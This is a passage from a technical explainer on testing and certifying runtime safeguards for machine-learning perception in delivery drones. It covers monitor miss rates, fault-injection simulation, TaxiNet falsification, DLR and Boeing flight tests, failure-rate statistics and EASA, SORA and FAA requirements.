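The last row shows that testing the monitor and the fallback separately can understate the danger. One team might test the monitor on recorded pictures while another tests the fallback on calm, clear days and finds one failure in 1,000. Both results could be correct, but the drone would still be four times as dangerous as the sum indicates, because it mostly falls back in wind and fog.

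The sum is pessimistic because it treats every missed error as dangerous. If the drone looks again before it falls back, d counts only the flags that remain afterwards, and m must include errors that get through because a second look was misleading. The sum also needs a separate term for any danger while the drone is looking again.

### Held-out and corrupted pictures

Developers can test the monitor without an aircraft by running it and the perception model on labelled pictures kept out of training. They then count the errors the monitor misses and the false alarms it raises, as Dario and colleagues did for runways.

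The number of errors in the test set matters more than the number of pictures. If the monitor misses 5 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the first term of the hazard sum could be from about 0.0002 to 0.0011. But at 0.01 errors per hour, collecting 100 natural errors would take about 10,000 flight hours.

Developers therefore also provoke errors by adding blur, noise or fog to good pictures. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists other useful inputs, such as cases that fall between the training examples and cases near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). However, artificial errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. A monitor that catches 95% of errors caused by added noise might catch far fewer of those caused by duckweed.

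Developers should also reserve whole flights for testing and keep them out of training. If they split individual frames at random, almost identical pictures of the same lawn end up in both the training and test sets, and the test results look better than they should.

Even a perfect set of test images can't show whether the model flags low confidence early enough, or what the camera would record after the drone reacts.

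### Closed-loop simulation with injected faults

In a closed-loop simulation, the drone acts on its perception output, and its movement determines the next image. This matters because the effect of a perception error depends on where the drone is. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a fast drone that misjudges its surroundings, which can be fatal near a wall but harmless in an empty hallway.

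Testers then inject faults. They might freeze the picture, delay the flag, or switch off the rangefinder just as the fallback starts. Suppose the drone descends towards the yard at 2 m/s, can decelerate at 2 m/s², and receives a low-confidence flag 4 m above the ground. The stopping-distance formula gives it at most 1.5 seconds to react. Testers can lengthen the delay in small steps until the simulated drone touches the ground. If it does so at a delay of only 0.9 seconds, some part of the system is adding stopping distance that the formula does not account for.

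Simulation also makes it easy to test combinations of faults. Twenty faults form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at ten heights takes 1,900 runs. The Brixton accident, in which a position warning coincided with an automatic return, shows why pairs are worth testing.

However, a simulation contains only the faults and scenery someone put into it. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a framework for varying the scenery. It generates scenarios within an ODD and at its edges, and uses a game engine to render rain, snow, fog and different daylight. Developers still have to compare the results with real pictures, because a network that handles rendered snow well may handle real snow badly.

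### Searching for failures automatically

Falsification searches for cases in which the system breaks a safety rule, whereas random simulation spends most of its time on cases the drone handles easily. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used falsification to test TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network. They described runway scenarios in a language that allows ranges and probabilities instead of fixed values, and software searched these scenarios for failures. After tracing the causes, they retrained the network on synthetic images, which eliminated several of the failures and improved its overall performance.

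Chakraborty and Bansal searched more systematically. They simulated a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s using a version of TaxiNet and a camera on its right wing. They counted it as a failure if the aircraft strayed 10 m or more from the centreline.

Their aim was to find every starting state from which the aircraft would eventually fail. This set is called the backward reachable tube. For a starting state x, they calculated the smallest margin at any later time τ:

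V(x) = min_τ (10 − |p(τ)|)

where p(τ) is the distance from the centreline in metres. If V(x) is zero or negative, the aircraft leaves the runway.

Chakraborty and Bansal divided the possible states into a grid of about a million points, with 101 values each for distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading. At each point, the simulator rendered the picture the camera would take there, and the network and controller turned it into a steering command. The software could then work backwards from the runway edge, marking each state from which the command would carry the aircraft into a state already known to be unsafe.

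This saves time because the software renders each picture only once, however many routes pass through that point. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. The paper estimates that simulating every route separately, at 6 seconds each, would take 67.5 days. That estimate seems to assume nearly a million routes, but the paper gives the number as about 100,000, which would take only about a week. Even then, the method would be about 25 times as fast.

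The failures had several causes:

- Near the edge of the runway, with the aircraft pointing away from the centreline, the camera recorded too little of the runway for a good estimate.
- The aircraft failed from more starting states on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing had a narrower view of the runway from there.
- From some positions, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly.

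Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking, so a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have about an even chance of missing it. The marking would also be a good test for a monitor, because the picture was an ordinary daylight view.

The analysis covers one simulated runway at two times of day, and it can miss failures between grid points. It also becomes impractical for more complicated motion. For an indoor robot whose state has five numbers, the grid had 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days. A drone's state needs at least nine numbers, three each for position, velocity and orientation. With only 21 values for each number, the grid would have about 800 billion points. Chakraborty and Bansal suggest methods that sample the states instead of a full grid.

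The study did not include a safeguard, but developers could add one by running the monitor on the same pictures and replacing the steering command with the fallback whenever the monitor rejects a picture. The remaining unsafe states would be those from which the safeguard fails.

### Proving the switch and the fallback

A formal proof covers every case that its model allows, including cases that no tester thought of. It works well for the switching logic because that logic is small. For example, a drone might have three modes (flying normally, looking again and falling back), a count of zero to three looks used, a flag that is on or off, a battery that is sufficient or low, and a rangefinder that works or has failed. That makes 96 combinations. A program can check a rule such as "the drone never descends while the flag is on" against every combination and every step from one to another.

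The perception model is far harder to test. A single picture contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody can define mathematically which of the possible pictures show a person lying in a yard. Aviation's usual checks don't help much. For ordinary software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, partly to find code that no requirement calls for. Cofer points out that a neural network reaches 100% on this measure too easily. It performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so engineers can't use the measure to find unintended behaviour.

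Proofs are more realistic for small networks that take only a few numbers as input. Cofer reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network whose inputs are aircraft positions rather than images. A verification program confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

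A proof of the switch that assumes the flag comes on whenever the perception model is wrong does not cover cases where the model is wrong but confident. The fallback must also be simple enough to prove correct. In an earlier presentation, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the learned component. Climbing is probably simple enough, but landing among people is not unless another system establishes that the ground is clear.

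### Flight tests in stages

Flight tests include the real wind, vibration and delays that a simulator may get wrong, but each flight covers only a few situations. Testers therefore usually begin with the safeguard disconnected from the controls. In a NASA campaign that Ancel (2024) describes, the first flights tested whether the system could respond appropriately to several hazards, and its commands steered the aircraft only later.

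The delivery drone could follow the same order. At first, the safeguard would only record when it would have interrupted a delivery. Testers could compare these records with the pictures and count missed errors and false alarms. They could not use the records to tell whether the fallback would have worked, because the drone never flew it. Next, they would let the safeguard take control high above an empty field with a pilot ready to intervene, and finally in a yard with mannequins.

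### The German flight tests

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes DLR's flight tests, which are a detailed example of the first stage. In October 2022, DLR flew a hexacopter, a drone with six propellers, at Cochstedt airport in Germany. It stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A small object detector looked for people in pictures from a downward-facing camera, at up to 15 frames a second. Mannequins took the place of people, so the drone never had to fly over anyone.

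One monitor checked that the drone was within its operational design domain (ODD), which required it to stay 20 to 50 m above the ground, fly no faster than 10 m/s, keep its camera within 10° of vertical, and remain inside set boundaries on the map. A second monitor checked each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, the same four properties that Dario and colleagues later used for runways. The system treated a detection as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the conditions.

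The team flew the same route 12 times and deliberately left the ODD on half of the flights:

| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes, at the lower height limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too low |
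| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forwards or backwards | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, with tape on the lens | Yes, but with blurred pictures |

The first flight had no mannequins, and a power problem ended the seventh after two minutes.

The researchers chose 587 of 6,993 pictures at random and labelled 684 objects in them by hand. They measured precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of labelled objects that the detector found).

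| | All flights | Within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The detector therefore missed 49% of the mannequins overall, but only 13% within the ODD. This is good evidence that the limits excluded conditions in which the detector worked badly. The published results combine all the flights, so they don't show which limit helped most. They also don't show how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded.

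Missing 13% of people is still far too high an error rate for a landing. Torens and colleagues expect a hovering drone to check the ground several times, which should help, but frames from the same spot tend to repeat the same mistakes. The tests also took place over one airfield with a fairly uniform background, and gardens would be harder.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01. In the clear pictures from flights within the ODD, it never fell below 0.1, so a threshold between those values would separate the two groups. Three layers of tape are an extreme case, though. In the runway experiment, a monitor using the same four properties missed most of the errors caused by a medium frosted-glass blur.

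The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. Their results appeared on a video stream for an operator, and a human pilot was to take over if the drone left the ODD. The tests therefore covered the flag but not the response or the switch. The detector and both monitors also ran on the same computer, so its failure could have stopped all three.

Torens and colleagues also consider the effects of false detections in service. A false detection that blocks one landing is not dangerous if the aircraft can wait or go elsewhere. If many aircraft receive false detections at the same time, they may run out of safe alternatives, and an attacker could try to cause this deliberately.

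### Turning a written ODD into monitor code

A mistake in translating the written limits into software would undermine every later test. Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated most of this translation in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A second program turns each limit into a rule in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. The same rules can check recorded flights and, later, run on board.

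For the Cochstedt flights, the height limits were 20 and 50 m above the ground. The autopilot records height above sea level, so the rules add 180 m for the airfield and raise alarms below 200 m and above 230 m, with warnings 5 m before each limit.

An engineer still has to manually enter such offsets and match the names in the ODD with those in the flight log, which can cause errors that are hard to notice. If the drone flew over a hill 20 m higher than the airfield, the rules would accept heights of 0 to 30 m above the ground instead of 20 to 50 m. The monitor used in the flight tests avoided this error by subtracting the ground height given by a terrain map.

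The researchers checked the generated rules on the Cochstedt logs and on simulated flights of a Boeing 737. In the simulations, they changed the autopilot's targets so that the aircraft left its permitted range of height, speed or angle. The monitor detected violations in the logs, but the paper does not report how many it detected or missed.

Some limits of a drone's operational design domain (ODD) have no matching sensor. A drone can measure its height, but it may have to get rain or cloud data from a weather service. If a sensor fails, the monitor can no longer check whether the drone is within its ODD, and Torens and colleagues conclude that the drone then cannot safely use the learned component. A safeguard test should therefore include the loss of each sensor the monitor depends on.

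### Boeing's taxiing tests

Boeing's tests went a step further, because the safeguard controlled the aircraft. They were part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer describes the system that Collins built around Boeing's taxiing network. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network:

- The preferred monitor calculated it from GPS velocity.
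- A conventional vision program detected the centreline in the camera picture. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and could also correct the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor calculated it from acceleration when neither of the others was available.

A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. If this estimate showed that the aircraft might leave the runway, the safeguard slowed or stopped it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so it was also a way of looking again. A fourth monitor checked whether the pictures resembled the training data, and its result could allow the aircraft to resume normal taxiing.

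To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In the simulations Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team had also used formal specifications to generate the selector and the part that chose between normal, slow and stop, with a proof that both were correct.

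The programme also tested its methods on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the system detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing and steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the system stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

Unlike the German tests, these covered the flag, the response and the switch together. The GPS and inertial monitors did not use the camera, so a bad picture could not affect them. Neither account gives the number of runs, false alarms or failures, so readers cannot estimate a rate. The tests also involved taxiing aircraft, which can simply stop. DARPA's programme manager said the methods still needed important work before real use, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

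Collins later used a similar design for collision avoidance, with a conventional planner as the backup. The demonstrations included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so these demonstrations tested the switch but not camera-based perception.

### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose a drone completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

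(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that dangerous events occur at most once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, takes about 300,000 flight hours without one. That would take 34 years for a single drone flying day and night, or 300 days for a hundred drones each flying ten hours a day. If one dangerous event occurs, the requirement rises to about 470,000 hours.

A drone that exactly meets the target of 10⁻⁵ dangerous events per hour has only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing 300,000 hours without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1/28 of the target.

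A small number of test flights can reveal faults but can't show that the failure rate is low. Even if the 14 successful tests of the F-16 safety filter are treated as independent trials, they are still consistent with a failure rate of almost one in five.

Testing the terms of the hazard sum separately takes much less time. To show that at most one fallback in 1,000 fails, testers need 3,000 fallbacks without a failure. At the natural rate of 0.1 per hour, these would take 30,000 hours, but testers can trigger one every minute and finish in 50 hours. To show that the monitor misses at most 5% of errors, they need it to catch about 60 errors without missing any.

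The trials must be independent and resemble real use, or the bound does not apply. Triggering the fallback 3,000 times over the same field on a calm afternoon mostly repeats one trial. Simulation can supply millions of hours, but the bound then applies only to the simulated drone. Closed-loop tests in fog, wind and low light are still needed to check whether the monitor and the fallback fail together.

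### New weather and new software

Test results apply to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the drone passed its tests in summer, with 0.01 perception errors per hour and a monitor that missed 5% of them. In snow, the model makes 0.1 errors per hour and the monitor misses 30%. If snow covers the ground for a tenth of the flight hours, the first term of the hazard sum rises from 0.0005 to

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00345

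which is about seven times as high. Developers should therefore report results separately for each condition, so that an operator can recalculate the total for a new town or season.

Passing a test in one difficult condition doesn't show that a network will pass in easier ones. When Chakraborty and Bansal repeated their analysis at nine in the evening, some failures disappeared because it was too dark for the network to pick up the misleading marking. A network that passed only at night could therefore still steer the aircraft off the runway in the morning. Other failures appeared elsewhere on the runway, where the centreline was too dark.

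A software update can have similar effects, even if it improves the perception model. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, but the monitor is still tuned to the old version and now misses 20% of them. The first term doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001. This can easily happen with monitors that use confidence scores or the network's internal values, because retraining changes both.

A monitor that relies on GPS or a rangefinder does not have this problem. Cofer describes the hope that runtime assurance will eventually let developers change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. That hope is reasonable for the proof of the switch, and for the fallback tests if the drone still enters the fallback from the same range of states. But developers still need to measure the error rate, the monitor's miss rate and the number of false alarms again.

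After an update, developers can retest the model on the recorded pictures and every failure found so far, then repeat the automated search, since retraining may have introduced new failures. The new model can then run alongside the old one in flight, without controlling the drone, so that testers can compare their outputs on the same pictures. They should also repeat some fallbacks in flight, even if nobody has changed the fallback, because a slower model on a shared computer could delay it. Two of Amazon's drones fell from the sky in Oregon after an update affected their altitude readings. The readings wrongly indicated that the drones had landed, and shutting down the propellers was the correct response to a landing.

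## What do aviation authorities ask for?

A delivery firm needs an authority's approval before its drones land in customers' yards, and must provide evidence about the whole operation, including the safeguard. In the European Union, the binding rules apply to drone operations in general, while the requirements specific to machine learning were still guidance or drafts in autumn 2026.

These documents have different legal force. Operators must comply with regulations. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the authority already accepts for satisfying a regulation, but an applicant may propose another. An industry standard can serve the same purpose once the authority accepts it. Guidance only describes what the authority is likely to expect.

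Guidance can still become binding for a particular aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports in its *AI Roadmap 2.0* that it already applies its machine-learning guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design.

### How SORA scales the evidence with the risk

EU Regulation 2019/947 requires a risk assessment for drone flights outside its simplest category, such as deliveries out of the pilot's sight. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), an acceptable means of compliance. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), an authority chosen by each member state assesses the operator's safety case and issues the authorisation.

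EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. The target is meant to ensure that drones endanger these people no more than crewed aircraft do. The delivery drone in the earlier hazard sum had 0.0006 dangerous events per hour, so it would meet the target only if fewer than one in 600 of those events killed somebody.

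SORA first assigns a ground risk class based on the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below. It then combines this class with the risk of meeting other aircraft to find the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. The tolerable rate of losing control of the operation falls by a factor of ten with each higher level. The table is for a drone up to 3 m across that flies at up to 35 m/s in airspace with little other traffic. The last column uses the 3/n formula for 95% confidence.

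| Ground below | Ground risk class | SAIL | Tolerable loss of control | Hours without a loss needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to the public | 1 | II | Once in 100 hours | 300 |
| Fewer than 50 people per km² | 4 | III | Once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 500 people per km² | 5 | IV | Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people per km² | 6 | V | Once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |

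If every dangerous event counts as a loss of control, the delivery drone's rate of 0.0006 per hour is within the limit for SAIL III but six times the limit for SAIL IV.

An operator can lower the ground risk class by reducing the harm a crash would do. A parachute backed by strong evidence can lower the class by two, which moves a drone flying over a suburb from SAIL V to SAIL III. But a parachute needs height to open, so it makes the cruise safer and does almost nothing in the last few metres above the yard, where the drone depends most on its perception model.

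The SAIL also determines who checks the design. EASA verifies it at SAIL IV. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, as a crewed aircraft does. Some operators hold a certificate that lets them authorise their own flights, but it does not let them approve a design that needs EASA's verification.

At SAIL III, an applicant declares that the drone meets a list of safety objectives. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA has consulted on ways to comply with objectives 5, 6, 18 and 24. Evidence about the safeguard fits naturally under objective 5, which concerns safe and reliable design. Objective 24 covers adverse conditions such as rain and wind.

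### What EASA's guidance asks of a learned component

SORA covers the operation as a whole. EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), sets out more detailed expectations for the perception model. EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. The general aim is that a system with a learned component should be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one.

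Issue 02 covers Level 1, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where AI can decide and act but a person can override every decision. EASA's example of Level 3 is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. A delivery drone that decides for itself whether to land probably also belongs in Level 3, so Issue 02 does not strictly apply to it. The objectives in Issue 02 are still a good guide to the evidence EASA would want.

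For ordinary software, authorities normally ask for a rigorous development process, and they reserve failure probabilities for hardware. A perception model will misclassify some pictures even if its developers followed every step correctly, so EASA wants its measured performance to be used in the safety assessment. EASA acknowledges that converting machine-learning results into the probabilities used in safety analysis is still difficult.

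Objective SA-01 asks for a safety assessment that addresses what is specific to machine learning. EASA lists ways to meet it, which it calls anticipated means of compliance (MOC). These are the most relevant to a low-confidence flag:

- **MOC-SA-01-3:** detect inputs outside the permitted conditions, and provide functions that keep the operation safe when they occur.
- **MOC-SA-01-4 and 5:** list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as data uncertainty or model uncertainty. The applicant should reduce data uncertainty as far as practical and assess its effect on the whole system. Model uncertainty comes under separate objectives for training and verification.
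- **MOC-SA-01-7 and 8:** use cautious estimates of how often the model fails, with a margin for the difference between its performance on training data and on new data.
- **MOC-SA-01-9:** where two components back each other up, check that their errors are uncorrelated.

If a model is wrong on 2% of its training pictures, and its developers can show that the error rate on new pictures is at most one percentage point higher, the assessment should use 3%. EASA also suggests finding the conditions in which errors cluster, because a model with an average error rate of 3% may be wrong far more often under trees.

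In MOC-SA-01-3, EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component from the operational domain of the system around it. This distinction helps in deciding whether the drone should look again or fall back to fixed rules. Suppose the colour-camera model works only in daylight, but the drone also has a thermal camera and may deliver at dusk. At dusk, the drone is outside the model's ODD but inside the system's domain, so it should be able to continue with the thermal camera. In thick fog, it is outside both. EASA holds that a system cannot perform its intended function outside its operational domain, so the drone should raise an alert and follow a safe procedure, such as climbing away.

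These limits are easy to check for height or speed but hard to check for images, for which EASA suggests an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. In EASA's earlier study with Daedalean, Cima and colleagues go further and call a check that inputs match the expected distribution an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. An applicant therefore cannot leave out the OOD check and rely on the model's own confidence, which is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs.

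Cima and colleagues also stress that a network must keep its guaranteed performance when developers move it to the aircraft's computer. Developers often compress a network to make it run faster there, which can shift its confidence scores. They should therefore test the threshold for the flag on that computer too. Cima and colleagues state that their study is not binding advice.

Two further objectives apply once the drone is in service. Under SA-02, the applicant decides which data to record. Under SA-03, the applicant sets metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking whether the original assumptions still hold. EASA wants the data to include near misses. For the delivery drone, that should mean recording every low-confidence flag, the drone's response and the outcome, which would give the authority information that accident reports leave out.

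Objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02 concern the risk that remains because nobody can fully explain or verify the network. The applicant has to judge whether that risk calls for additional protection. One option EASA gives is to monitor the model's output and switch to a traditional backup system, which is effectively runtime assurance. The backup then becomes part of the safety assessment and may have to be independent of the learned component.

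### What evidence would the delivery drone need?

To support the low-confidence flag, the applicant would need written operating limits for the perception model and test results showing how reliably the monitor detects that the drone has left those limits. The applicant would also need to report how often the monitor misses perception errors within the limits, because the model could mistake a pond for a lawn even there. Both tests should be run on the flight computer, with separate results for conditions such as shade and low sun.

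If the drone is allowed to look again, the applicant would have to justify any claim that two readings are better than one. In the earlier example, two "clear" readings reduced the chance that a person was under the drone to 0.3% if all errors were independent, but only to 0.8% if the model could not detect 2% of people from any viewpoint. EASA's request for cautious estimates suggests using 0.8% unless tests support the lower figure. MOC-SA-01-9 covers duplicate components, but its check for correlated errors also makes sense for repeated looks. The applicant would also need to show that the drone can still climb away and reach a landing site after the last permitted look.

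The evidence for the landing rule has to relate the remaining chance of error to the safety target. Suppose the drone lands four times an hour, with a 0.8% chance each time of landing on a person. It would land on someone about once every 31 hours. If those people count as uninvolved, the drone would meet SORA's target only if fewer than about one in 32,000 landings on a person were fatal. No authority is likely to accept a drone landing on people this often, whatever the fatality rate.

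The applicant may do better to change the operation than to improve the model. The 0.8% figure is based on a person being in the yard before one landing in five. If asking customers to stay indoors reduces that to one landing in 500, the chance of a person below after two "clear" readings falls to about 0.007%. The drone would then land on somebody once in about 3,800 hours. That is still too often for SAIL IV, but it is a 120-fold reduction without retraining the model.

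EASA's human-factors objectives are also relevant if the drone hands control to a remote pilot. The system should be able to diagnose a failure and give the user the relevant information (HF-31), and to propose a solution (HF-32). In the Rugby accident, an alert designed to meet HF-32 would have shown the pilot a manoeuvre that still worked, instead of leaving him to try return-to-home.

Even defining the limits takes considerable work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes processes for specifying the system's operational domain and the learned component's ODD. It demonstrates them on collision avoidance, so a firm that delivers to yards would have to adapt them.

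### European rules and standards still in draft

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules have to take the Act into account. As part of its response, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, with draft specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA intends these to cover the aviation domains named in the Act first and possibly others later (EASA, 2026).

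EASA planned a second notice for 2026 that would build the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The September 2026 summary lists the first notice but not a second. Drone makers should follow this work, because EASA names them among the affected stakeholders in its plan for the new rules.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, is the draft that best fits the delivery drone. It extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes an independent oversight system that would replace a watchful human. It also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system gathers experience in real conditions. These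 operations resemble the first stage of flight testing.

The main industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing a process for developing and approving machine-learning systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion document with use cases is due in June 2027.

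An applicant can study the draft but cannot yet rely on it as an accepted way to comply. Even after the standard is published, an authority will have to decide whether to recognise it and for which systems.

### ASTM F3269 and the United States

ASTM F3269, a runtime assurance standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, gives applicants a recognised structure for the monitor and the fallback. It does not provide a method for training the perception model or collecting its data. An authority still has to accept the standard's use for a particular aircraft.

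The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a rule that applicants can comply with. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A delivery drone with a fixed perception model uses learned AI, so the applicant can test the same version that will fly. If the model kept learning from each yard it visited, its earlier test results would gradually become less useful.

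US delivery firms have flown beyond the pilot's visual line of sight under air carrier certificates combined with exemptions or waivers. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. Operators would need a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations and a certificate for larger or riskier ones. A final rule may differ, so anyone planning flights would need to check the rules in force.

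### Does a verified fallback justify less assurance for the model?

Supporters of reduced assurance argue that a verified fallback should allow developers to do less work on the perception model. Development standards in conventional aviation can already allow a lower assurance level for one of two independent components if both would have to fail to cause an accident. With reduced assurance, developers would also put more effort into the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which they can verify much more thoroughly than a neural network.

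Using a monitor and fallback could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the model makes one error every 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback together handle all but one in 1,000 of those errors. A dangerous event then occurs once every 100,000 hours. Showing that the model alone achieves that rate would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, while showing that the monitor and fallback miss only one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials.

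Critics reply that this works only if the drone rarely uses its fallback, because each use carries some risk. The table shows how reliable the fallback must be for its failures to cause at most one dangerous event per 100,000 hours.

| How often the drone falls back | Highest tolerable failure rate of the fallback | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 300 |
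| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Once in 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Once an hour | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If the drone falls back once an hour, the number of trials required equals the number of hours needed to test the model alone, but testers can trigger fallbacks much more often than once an hour.

Industrial safety engineers make a similar distinction. The general standard IEC 61508 treats a protective function as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. The delivery drone in the hazard calculation falls back once every ten hours, so if it flies ten hours a day, it falls back daily. Engineers should therefore assess the fallback as a regular part of the flight.

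A fallback also cannot respond to errors that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the model's errors, each missed error causes a dangerous event, and at most one such event is allowed per 100,000 hours. The model can then make at most one error per 5,000 hours. Developers therefore have to measure the model's error rate, no matter how good the fallback is.

In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at assurance levels A or B, the two highest, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also rules out reducing the assurance level of items within a learned component. A backup system may compensate for gaps in the evidence about how the network was trained or how well people can explain it, but it cannot replace the safety assessment. The wording is somewhat unclear on how these limits apply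 to a conventional fallback that is entirely separate from the learned component.

EASA plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system that makes operations safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. Having a fallback is a separate matter from this overall safety benefit. A landing aid without a fallback could still provide the benefit by preventing many accidents, but a drone with an excellent fallback would not if it were no safer than a delivery van.

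The supporters' argument is convincing for the network's internal workings, which engineers can't fully verify anyway, but not for the rates of missed errors and false alarms, because the safety of the whole system depends on both. A reasonable compromise would be to credit a fallback only up to a stated frequency of use. If the approval assumed one fallback in 100 hours and the drone's records showed one in 10 hours, the operator would have to fix the cause or restrict flights until the rate came down. Applicants are already asked to define such thresholds under Objective SA-03.
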